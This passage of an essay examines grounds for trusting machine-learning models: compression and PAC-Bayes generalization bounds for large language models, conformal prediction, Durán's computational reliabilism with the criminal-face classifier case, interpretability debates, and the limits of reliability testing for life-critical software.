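The sum penalizes coefficients more heavily on higher powers of $x$. If $\gamma$ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on $x$ and 32,768 when it is on $x^{15}$. The polynomial can still take any shape its terms allow, but fitting uses the high powers only when they improve the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson calls this preference for low powers a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on what the model can express.

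He compared this polynomial, with powers up to 15, with an ordinary one of the same size and a quadratic one. On three problems, with varying amounts of data, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the other two. A version with powers up to 150 fitted pure noise perfectly and still gave reasonable curves for structured data, so it showed benign overfitting too.

What matters for Wilson is how many parameters the data actually determine. One estimate is the effective dimensionality,

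$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the training error rises when the parameters move in direction $i$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets what counts as sharp. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, with $\lambda = 100$ in ten directions and $\lambda = 0.001$ in the other 990. If $\alpha = 1$, its effective dimensionality is about 11. In the second descent, this number falls as the parameter count rises.

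The polynomial shows that a model with a huge number of parameters need not overfit. This doesn't guarantee that any particular network will avoid overfitting, because someone specified the polynomial's penalty explicitly, whereas a network's preference for simple solutions comes from its design and training. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference. We therefore have to measure a given network's simplicity, for example by compressing it.

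### A guarantee from file size

The countable hypothesis bound turns compressed size into a guarantee. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model $h$ on a list fixed in advance satisfies

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the expected error of model $h$ on new cases, and $\hat{R}(h)$ is its average error on the $n$ training examples. $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible error on one case. $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. $P(h)$ is a weight given to each model before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. "Countable" means the models can be put in a list, as any models stored on a computer can.

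The proof extends Hoeffding's inequality, which covers a single model chosen in advance. Training selects from a vast number of models, some of which will fit the training set by luck. To allow for this, we divide the accepted chance of failure, $\delta$, among all the models, giving model $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$. A model with a smaller share gets a wider margin. Since the shares add up to at most $\delta$, the chance that at least one model exceeds its margin is at most $\delta$. The guarantee therefore covers whichever model training selects, regardless of the training method.

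File size enters through the choice of weights. If shorter files get larger weights, a model that fits in $C$ bits satisfies

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \leq C\ln 2 + 2\ln C.$$

Take a billion independent training examples, an error between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence. If the model compresses to 8 million bits, or one megabyte, the gap between training error and true error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8{,}000{,}000 \times 0.693 + 32 + 3}{2 \times 10^9}} \approx 0.053.$$

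An uncompressed model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. The same calculation gives a bound of about 2.4, which theorists call vacuous because the error can never exceed 1. With these examples, the bound becomes informative only when the model file is smaller than about 2.9 bits per training example, and halving the bound requires a file a quarter of the size.

The number of parameters affects the guarantee only through the size of the file, and a billion parameters with a simple pattern can fit in a small file. The guarantee is valid for any file format, as long as the format is chosen before seeing the data, though a poor choice makes the guarantee looser.

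Both this view and Scorzato's epistemic complexity measure a model by the length of a description. The learning theorists, however, use a theorem to connect that length to an error rate.

The bound is a weak way to find out the error rate, though. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin of 0.053 from about 670 held-out cases, while the bound uses a billion training examples. The bound is mainly useful because it helps explain why a large network can predict well.

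### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from one model to a probability distribution over models. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) A standard version, given by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}R(h) \leq \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

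$P$ is again a distribution fixed before seeing the data, and $Q$ is one chosen afterwards. The guarantee concerns the average error of models drawn from $Q$. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. If $P$ gives equal weight to 1,024 models and $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the term is 10 bits. If $Q$ instead spreads its weight evenly over 64 models that do about equally well, the term is only 4 bits, because we no longer have to specify which of the 64 we mean.

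Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied the method to prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognize hate speech and searched automatically for a good prompt. The network stayed fixed, so the penalty depended only on how improbable the prompt was under a language model. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A much longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, had a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%. The better bound is only slightly below the 50% error rate of random guessing, but it came from at most 160 examples.

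Researchers are still tightening the inequalities. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a newer version to language models that grade other models' work. This version contains a constant that researchers can set to its best value without widening the margin or holding back data.

### Bounds for language models

Bounds for language models usually limit the loss on each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a probability of one in eight means a loss of 3 bits. A model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has the chance-level loss, and a bound above that level is vacuous.

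In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) computed bounds for two older models. They inserted a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a combination of features from a fixed dictionary. The penalty in their bounds depends on the number of ways to choose the features in use, rather than on the number of parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models they considered were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a given amount of computing. Their penalty has several parts, and the largest is proportional to the number of bits per parameter divided by the number of tokens per parameter. This part does not grow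 with model size, because the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. Other parts shrink, so the guarantee improves as models grow. The last row of the table converts their worked example of a typical model into bits.

| Model | Parameters | Measured loss | Bound | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 124 million | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 2 billion | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
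| Typical model (Finzi and colleagues) | not specified | about 2.9 | about 5.5 | about 15.6 |

All three bounds are "non-vacuous", meaning better than chance, but that is a low standard. A loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 1 in 165 for the correct token. The bound for GPT-2 Small guarantees only about 1 in 29,000, compared with about 1 in 50,000 by chance.

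Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that, with their 70,000 test sequences, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss would give a tighter bound. It would add about 0.1 bits to the measured loss, whereas their method adds more than 7. They accept the looser bound because they want it to relate accuracy to the model's internal structure. Their evidence for that relation is limited, since the features they count as in use make up 98% of Gemma's dictionary and 99% of GPT-2's.

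Finzi and colleagues prove a much tighter bound, but it applies only to the contexts in the training text. It limits how badly the model would predict if the token following each context were drawn again. People who use a language model give it new contexts, which the bound does not cover. A bound for whole new documents is harder to get because there are far fewer documents than tokens. Earlier researchers obtained one only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged the models' performance.

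Better compression should help, and *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compress a model by recording how to train it again. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a stronger "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects which of them the student trains on. Anyone with the same starting model and random seed can generate the same candidates, so the compressed file only has to list which ones the teacher selected. When the two models nearly agree, almost any candidate is acceptable, so the choice takes very few bits to record.

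The size of this file depends on how much the student learns from the teacher, not on the student's number of parameters. The file takes about one bit per parameter for models trained on the best mix of size and data, compared with three or four bits for methods that round each parameter. At the same loss, larger models compressed to smaller files than small ones. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters, and these also improve with size. At one bit per parameter, a model with a billion parameters still takes 125 megabytes, which is far longer than a textbook theory.

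### Compressed models and deployed models

Many of these guarantees do not apply to the model people would use. Finzi and colleagues' theorem covers a version with rounded parameters, whose predictions are mixed with a small amount of random guessing to keep the loss finite. In requential coding, the guarantee applies to the student model.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) illustrate the difference in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then trained a student to imitate this teacher by fitting only a small set of new numbers, from which a fixed rule computes changes to the original model's parameters. Storing the student's changes took, on average, about 1/15,000 of the space needed for the teacher's.

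Only these changes count toward the penalty, because the original model was fixed beforehand. In all four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. These figures are much more useful than those for loss per token. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so someone who wanted the guarantee could use the student and accept its lower accuracy. The argument requires the original model to be independent of the training questions, but many of those questions came from public collections that may already have been in the original model's training data.

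Bazinet and colleagues found a way to bound the original network's error rate. They train a simpler substitute that has a good guarantee of its own, then count how often the two models disagree on fresh, unlabeled cases. Whenever the network is wrong, either the substitute is wrong too or the two disagree. The network's error rate is therefore at most the substitute's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, with a margin for sampling error.

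They tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes with a test error of 5.84%. The bound was 35.1% with a compressed substitute and 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes substitute. An older kind of bound, based on the size of the network's weights, gave $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ percent. The tightest bound, 17.4%, came from an ordinary held-out test rather than a measure of complexity. They trained the substitute on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest.

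In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) also object that earlier bounds apply to altered models. They divide the possible inputs into 200 regions and derive a bound from how the training images are spread across them. For 30 unaltered image networks with up to 645 million parameters, they report bounds well below the error rate of random guessing. For one network with a test error of 20.3%, the bound ranges from 30.0% to 40.1%, depending on the choice of regions.

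The theorem as stated allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, so it cannot be correct without a further assumption. The amount added to the training error does not depend on the network, and with the simplest choice of regions it is always about 36.7 percentage points. Suppose a lookup table stores every training image with its label and gives a wrong answer for everything else. Its training error is zero and its true error is almost 100%, but the formula would limit its true error to about 36.7%.

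### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. Instead of bounding a model's error rate, it turns each output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any model. To get 90% coverage from our spam filter:

1. Set aside 19 labeled emails that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each email a score, equal to one minus the probability that the filter assigned to the correct label. A high score means the filter did badly.
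3. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold. The rank is 90% of 20, the number of calibration emails plus one. Suppose the threshold is 0.70.
4. For each new email, output every label whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

If the filter gives a new email a 92% probability of being spam, the output is "spam" alone. If it gives 60%, both labels pass and the output is "spam or not spam".

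The proof is short. If the new email comes from the same source as the 19 calibration emails, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is one of the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%, and in that case the correct label is in the set. Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument holds for any number of parameters, and even if the filter is bad. A bad filter would give the calibration emails high scores, so the threshold would be high and most outputs would contain both labels.

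The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new emails. With 19 calibration emails, the coverage a particular user gets typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points. With 1,000, the typical difference is about one point.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all kinds of email. In the earlier mix of 95% English and 5% Portuguese emails, coverage could be 92% for the English emails and only 52% for the Portuguese ones, and still be 90% overall. The builders can fix this by calibrating separately on Portuguese emails, if they know which groups matter and have enough examples of each.

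Average coverage can mislead even without such groups. Suppose the filter has 90% coverage overall and half its outputs contain both labels. Those outputs are always right, so all the errors fall in the other half, where coverage is only 80%. Someone who acts only when the filter gives a single answer will therefore be wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as the 90% figure suggests.

The guarantee doesn't apply to each individual email, however much calibration data there is. Almost every email is unique, so the calibration set contains no identical ones from which to learn how often the filter is right. Mathematicians have shown that, without assumptions about how similar cases behave, a method that guarantees coverage for every possible input must give sets too large to be useful.

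### Average loss under the sampling assumption

The main objection to this approach is that it guarantees only a low average loss on cases from the same source as the data. Someone relying on a model may care more about one group of users, one kind of catastrophic error or next year's cases. A bound on loss per token is even less relevant to what users want to know, because a model can predict text well and still give false answers.

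The theorists generally claim no more than this. Wilson tries to explain why large networks predict well on new data, and says that deep learning is not fully understood. Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds fail when the cases in use differ from those in training, unless labeled examples of the new cases are available. With such examples, no penalty for complexity is needed, only the ordinary margin for a test set.

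This reply is fair, and the theory refutes the claim that nobody can bound the error rate of a model with billions of parameters. But a test on a few thousand fresh cases gives a tighter figure than the bounds from training data, so for anyone who can collect those cases, the bounds are mostly useful for explaining why the model is accurate.

The theorists can also partly answer the complaint that averages treat all errors alike. The theorems allow any loss with a fixed maximum, so we could count a lost newsletter as 1 and a lost hospital letter as 100. But $\Delta$ then rises from 1 to 100, and the margin from 10,000 test emails rises from 0.0136 to 1.36. If the filter loses 3% of newsletters and no hospital letters, its average loss is at most 0.03, so the margin is at least 45 times the average loss. Reducing the margin to 0.0136 again would take 100 million emails. Inequalities that take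 account of how much the losses vary can give smaller margins, but the test must still include enough hospital letters to show how often the filter loses one.

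## The view that sound methods and practice justify trust without inspection

Durán thinks people can justifiably trust a model on broader grounds than a statistical guarantee, including how its builders designed and tested it, how well it fits established science, and whether other experts have scrutinized its results. These grounds don't require anyone to follow what happens inside the model.

### From reliable processes to reliable algorithms

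The view comes from process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. In its simplest version, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) explains that a process usually counts as reliable if it produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant range of situations. There is no exact threshold, but eyesight in good light is reliable enough and wishful thinking is not. The theory is "externalist", meaning that justification can depend on facts the believer cannot check by reflection alone. For example, someone with exactly our experiences in a world full of mirages would have fewer justified beliefs than we do.

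Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations. Paul Humphreys had called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Large simulations are opaque in this sense to everyone who uses them. Durán and Formanek reply that researchers are still justified in trusting a simulation's results if it is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup makes another good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

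For Goldman, it is enough that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek, in their theory of computational reliabilism, also expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge a simulation. For example, if a simulation of housing segregation starts from a random arrangement of households, a faulty random number generator makes the results untrustworthy, so researchers need reasons for trusting the generator too.

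They name four sources of reliability: checks that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations, agreement among differently built models, the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge. They consider the checks stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but have no way to measure how much each source contributes.

Durán's 2025 version extends the theory to machine learning. On this version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. Following the philosopher William Alston, Durán again treats reliability as a propensity rather than a track record. A good record can be short or lucky, so people also need other evidence, which he calls reliability indicators.

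### Three types of indicator

One type of indicator is technical performance. For example, researchers who build a program to predict the course of a disease can compare its forecasts with the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. Indicators can also count against a system. The software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm. People could have recognized all these warning signs without reading the code.

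Another type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how far an algorithm draws on accepted theories, concepts and expertise. Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. Its builders had given it a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and it suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán imagines a second system that makes the same suggestion from data analysis alone. Researchers would not be justified in believing the second system's suggestion until they had fitted it into what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

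The remaining type is the social construction of reliability, the debates, replications and tests through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's results. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defenses against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The original team agreed that its suggestion applied only in some circumstances, and further laboratory tests supported the drug.

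Durán argues that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with scientific knowledge. One network that predicted the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate for the care those patients had received, but hospitals treat patients with asthma differently, and physicians wanted to know each patient's risk under the same care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low scores could have removed the care that kept their risk low.

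### The face classifier

Durán's main example of an unreliable algorithm is the criminal-face classifier. Durán treats its score of 0.954 as accuracy, but that figure is the area under the ROC curve. The original paper, reissued with a reply to critics as *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016), gives the accuracy as 89.51%. Calling everyone "non-criminal" would have been right for 61% of the photographs. The mistake does not undermine Durán's argument, because 89.51% is still a high score.

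Even so, it tells us little about a man chosen from the general population, as Wu and Zhang themselves pointed out. They assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of the population are criminals. Out of 100,000 men, it would then correctly flag about 320 of the 360 criminals, but it would also flag about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is

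$$\frac{320}{320 + 6{,}975} \approx 4.4\%.$$

In Wu and Zhang's own collection, where 39% of the men were criminals, the same rates give a chance of about 89%. Wu and Zhang said they strongly opposed any practical use of their methods.

Even the 4.4% figure depends on the assumption that the network detects something related to crime. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) argues that there is no good reason to believe it does. The photographs of criminals came from police sources, and the others from the internet, mostly from the websites of employers such as law firms. Any consistent difference between these sources would match the labels exactly.

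Wu and Zhang had tried to rule this out by removing backgrounds, evening out the tones and adding visible noise to hide traces of particular cameras. Accuracy fell to 76.88% with the most noise, still well above chance. But these steps could not remove differences in expression or social class. Wu and Zhang admitted they had not controlled for socioeconomic status, and guessed that the network would do worse if they had. Their students and colleagues also found the typical non-criminal faces somewhat more relaxed. A man posing for his employer's website may well look more relaxed than one posing for an identity card.

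The labels are also a problem. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person, taken before the person thinks of committing a crime, after they decide to commit one, after the crime, in prison, and after release. The face does not change distinctively at any of these points, so there is no sensible place to switch the label from "non-criminal" to "criminal".

These doubts concern how common crime is, how the photographs were collected and what the labels mean, which are all matters outside the network. Someone who sees no need to inspect the network can therefore still distinguish predictive success from reliability. Durán adds that inspection could not have supplied the missing justification, because it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

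That seems right about justifying trust, but information about features can still help undermine it. Wu and Zhang computed typical faces for each group, and some critics who saw them suspected that the network was only detecting smiles.

The case is also less decisive than Durán suggests. A learning theorist could say that the test set was unlike the conditions of use, and that a test on a random sample of men would have exposed the problem. Durán also makes the stronger claim that no score could justify such a label, partly because the network has no connection to established knowledge about crime. That is hard to reconcile with his own definition, under which the network's outputs would be justified if it had a propensity to label people correctly, even without support from criminology. It is more defensible to say that criminology gives strong evidence that the network has no such propensity.

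### Whether to require interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against the common belief that the main problem with networks is that they are "black boxes". Words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is unclear what would satisfy a demand for interpretability. People also usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, which they may be able to get in other ways. For example, an auditor can test a loan model for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

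Grote and colleagues report that Krishnan makes exceptions for scientific discovery and public trust. They question the exception for discovery, because scientists have to test a hypothesis by further research however a network arrived at it. Grote takes a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that models work on new patients or that clinicians make good decisions with them.

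Another argument is that requiring interpretability holds machines to a higher standard than people. A radiologist cannot describe the brain processes that make a shadow on a scan look like a tumor, and hospitals rely on the radiologist's training and results instead. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a recent version, aimed at the proposed right to an explanation of automated decisions. Critics say the right would demand more transparency than we expect from service industries, public policy or even the best science.

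The philosopher Uwe Peters defends the double standard. He argues that people who give reasons for a decision tend to act consistently with those reasons afterwards, whereas explaining a network's output has no such effect on the network.

Huang and Grote help to resolve this dispute by separating a model's reliability from a person's ability to contest one of its decisions. Reliability concerns the model's overall record, which experts can assess without explaining individual outputs. But someone refused a loan may need to know, for example, that earning $5,000 more would have changed the decision. Such an explanation is still an inefficient way to find errors in the data. We can therefore hold that people deserve explanations and that a model can be reliable without being interpretable.

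### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022) agrees in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists can be justified in trusting deep networks, but argues that none of the familiar grounds for trust explains why. A good record on test data is not enough, because networks with the same test score can behave differently in use. Also, in some kinds of data, extreme cases are so common and varied that even a large test set misses many of them.

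We trust physical instruments because a stable physical process connects their readings to the world. Radiation entering a Geiger counter knocks an electron loose, which knocks more electrons loose until there is a measurable charge. Users don't need to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes before anyone could fully explain how the lenses worked. A network, however, is a mathematical function, and Duede argues that its output does not come from a direct causal connection to the world.

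Simulations are mathematical too, but scientists know which equations a simulation solves, why the solution method works and when it fails. They know every arithmetic step a network performs, but not what general principles, if any, those steps implement.

Nor can we trust networks as we trust experts. A physicist can reasonably believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and reviewers approved the proof. This works only because somebody has checked the proof itself. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, Duede argues, nobody can evaluate them. (A language model that writes out a proof is an exception, since others can check the proof without trusting the model.)

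Networks differ less from physical instruments than they seem to. A network with fixed parameters is as stable as the mercury in a thermometer, and if it is attached to a camera, a physical process connects its output to the world. A more important difference is how much we can learn from a few tests. Mercury expands smoothly, so someone who checks a thermometer at 10 and 20 degrees can infer what it will do at 15. Adversarial examples rule out that kind of inference for networks, so it takes much more testing to establish the limits within which a network works.

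Duede concludes that networks need a new kind of justification, and suggests that researchers could study them by observation and experiment, as they study nature. Grote and colleagues object that he does not explain what this justification would involve beyond better tools for interpretation. They also mention Emily Sullivan's view that we can assess networks much as we assess simulations or simplified "toy" models.

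Duede's argument is only a limited threat to computational reliabilism, which does not rely on track records alone. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a case with other evidence. In Hubble Space Telescope images, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers trained a classifier on the volunteers' results and ran it on the full archive, where it found 2,487 new candidates. The researchers examined these themselves and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. They could judge the classifier's positive results without inspecting its inner workings, but they could not tell from this check how many trails it missed.

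*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also describes a case in which opacity does matter. Outside evidence can show that a model is wrong without showing how to fix it. Simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the center of our galaxy, for example, do not match all the observations. Researchers cannot trace how particular assumptions affect the results, so they do not know whether to change the physics, the numerical methods or the measurements.

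### Which cases count

Reliabilists face a version of the problem about the heavy smoker, who belonged to several classes with different survival rates, which they call the generality problem. As Beddor explains, a person's belief that there is a dog outside comes from vision, but also from vision in good light on a Tuesday afternoon, and these processes may have different success rates.

For networks, the differences can be extreme. In a 2019 experiment, researchers tested an image classifier on vehicles in many poses. It did very well on the usual poses but misclassified 97% of all possible ones, and it labeled an overturned school bus a snowplow. If reliability is measured over all possible poses, the classifier is unreliable, and nobody is justified in believing its label even for an ordinary bus on the road.

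The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, as summarized by Grote and colleagues, answers that we should count only a local range of cases similar to the actual one. The range must be wide enough that a correct output is not an accident. For a bus on the road, it might include other buses in different weather, but not overturned ones. For an email in Portuguese, it would include mainly other Portuguese emails, so a Portuguese speaker would not be justified in believing our spam filter's output, despite the filter's high overall accuracy.

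Durán also accepts that some algorithms are reliable only locally, such as Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Durán says that it succeeded in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local clinicians' best judgment. This is evidence that the system fit local practice poorly, but not necessarily that its recommendations were wrong.

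A local range is hard to use because, with an opaque network, we may not know which similarities affect the output. Narrow ranges also contain fewer test cases. If only 100 of our 10,000 test emails are similar enough to count, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows from 1.4 percentage points to 13.6.

### Dependence on good institutions

Grote and colleagues object that some of the indicators work only in a field with well-ordered standards. Expert approval and a history of successful use are good evidence if experts agree on what counts as proper use. But machine learning often disrupts the standards of the fields it enters. In criminal justice, for example, there is no agreement on how much judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it is supposed to provide, a better idea of when to trust these models.

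Research on criminal faces gives some support to this objection. Bowyer and colleagues discuss a later paper, by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy. Its "criminal" photographs were all printed mugshots digitized with one model of camera, while the others were photographs of live people from five different collections. Hashemi and Hall mentioned the different sources but thought they might have helped the classifier only slightly. The paper passed peer review at a journal with a well-regarded publisher, and Hashemi and Hall later agreed to retract it. Scientific debate eventually corrected the mistake, but anyone who relied on peer review when the paper was published would have been misled.

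Most people cannot evaluate such evidence themselves. Huang and Grote propose a division of labor in which experts test, document, audit and monitor models, while the public receives assurance that this work meets proper standards. They compare this arrangement to public trust in science, and it depends just as heavily on competent institutions.

Durán answers that justification is always provisional and that our best methods and practices are the most anyone can offer. This answer is reasonable in fields that already have working standards, as medicine did when researchers debated baricitinib, but less helpful in fields that lack them.

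### Whether the indicators track reliability

In computational reliabilism, justification depends on whether an algorithm is actually reliable, but people must judge this from the indicators. The indicators are useful only if algorithms that have them fail less often than algorithms that don't. Durán says they confer reliability, but deliberately leaves open how they do so, how much weight each deserves and what to do when they conflict.

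The face classifier presents one such conflict. Wu and Zhang tried four kinds of classifier, repeated their cross-validation ten times and checked for overfitting, so their work had several indicators of good technical performance, but it was poorly connected to scientific knowledge. Durán's verdict is clearly right, but he has no general rule for weighing technical performance against connection to scientific knowledge, and we would need one in less obvious cases.

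Hoeffding's inequality independently supports one indicator, a test on representative cases. No comparable result links the involvement of experts or the use of established theories to an error rate. Researchers could test for a link by scoring many models on these indicators before release and then comparing how often they fail. Durán instead offers individual examples, such as a successful drug suggestion, but one success is weak evidence about a system that could make many suggestions.

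Durán and Formanek require researchers to give further reasons for trusting the indicators themselves, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Goldman's theory avoids the problem by not requiring such reasons, but then people could be justified in trusting a model without having any way to tell that it is reliable.

Beddor is cautiously optimistic about combining reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Computational reliabilism already seems close to such a combination, since it requires both reliability and evidence of it. It allows much more varied evidence than Scorzato, who wants assumptions simple enough to review. But without a way to weigh that evidence, we can have reasons to trust a model more or less and still be unable to estimate how often it will fail.

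## The view that testing can support only modest claims of reliability

Durán counts good development methods as a reason to trust an algorithm, but gives no way to turn them into a failure rate. Dependability engineers, who assess the computers in aircraft and nuclear power stations, have had the same problem for decades. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that some industries assume good practice guarantees a very low failure rate. He finds surprisingly little data on how reliable the software produced by particular practices is. Better data would still give only the average reliability for a practice, and individual products would vary around it.

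He gives more weight to direct evidence, which comes from running the system under realistic conditions and counting its failures. The engineers argue that this evidence is sound but limited. It can support a claim that the system fails once in 10,000 cases, but rarely a claim that it fails once in a billion.

### How many tests a claim needs

Littlewood argues that it makes sense to speak of a program's probability of failure because nobody knows when an input that makes it fail will next arrive, even though the program will fail on that input again under the same circumstances. This also applies to a trained network with fixed parameters. The failure rate therefore depends on the operational profile, which is how often different kinds of input occur in actual use. Testers must choose their cases at those frequencies, and the result holds only for users with a similar profile.

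Suppose a hospital wants to know how often our spam filter loses appointment letters. If the filter loses each letter with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it handles $n$ letters without losing any is $(1-p)^n$. We want to rule out a loss rate of $p_0$ or more. For 95% confidence, we choose $n$ so that a filter with a loss rate of $p_0$ would have only a 5% chance of passing:

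$$(1-p_0)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

To support a loss rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the filter must handle about 30,000 letters without losing one. For a rate below 1 in a billion, it must handle about 3 billion. At 99% confidence, these figures rise to about 46,000 and 4.6 billion. If the filter loses one letter during the test, the 95% figure for 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000.

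Hoeffding's inequality would require about 184 million cases for a margin of 1 in 10,000, because it holds whatever the true error rate is. A test without failures needs far fewer cases, but halving the claimed error rate still roughly doubles the number needed.

Littlewood and the computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how long a system will keep working. Suppose it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and we began with no reason to favor any failure rate over another. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is then

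$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through the next 10 hours, it must already have run for 990 hours without a failure.

Testing can be enough when the requirement is modest. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a computer system shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Its designers originally wanted less than one failure per 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, which proved acceptable after engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant. After the station was licensed, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed for 99% confidence in the original target.

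### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Flight controls need much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with the same small probability $p$. The chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}.$$

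Suppose the chance of failure must be no more than one in a billion over ten hours. The average time to failure must then be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, and testers running a single copy should expect to wait that long for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they should still expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies, and that one failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the average time to failure.

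Programmers normally fix faults as they find them, and reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement by fitting a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the last bugs hardly ever cause a failure. Littlewood cites data on large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use.

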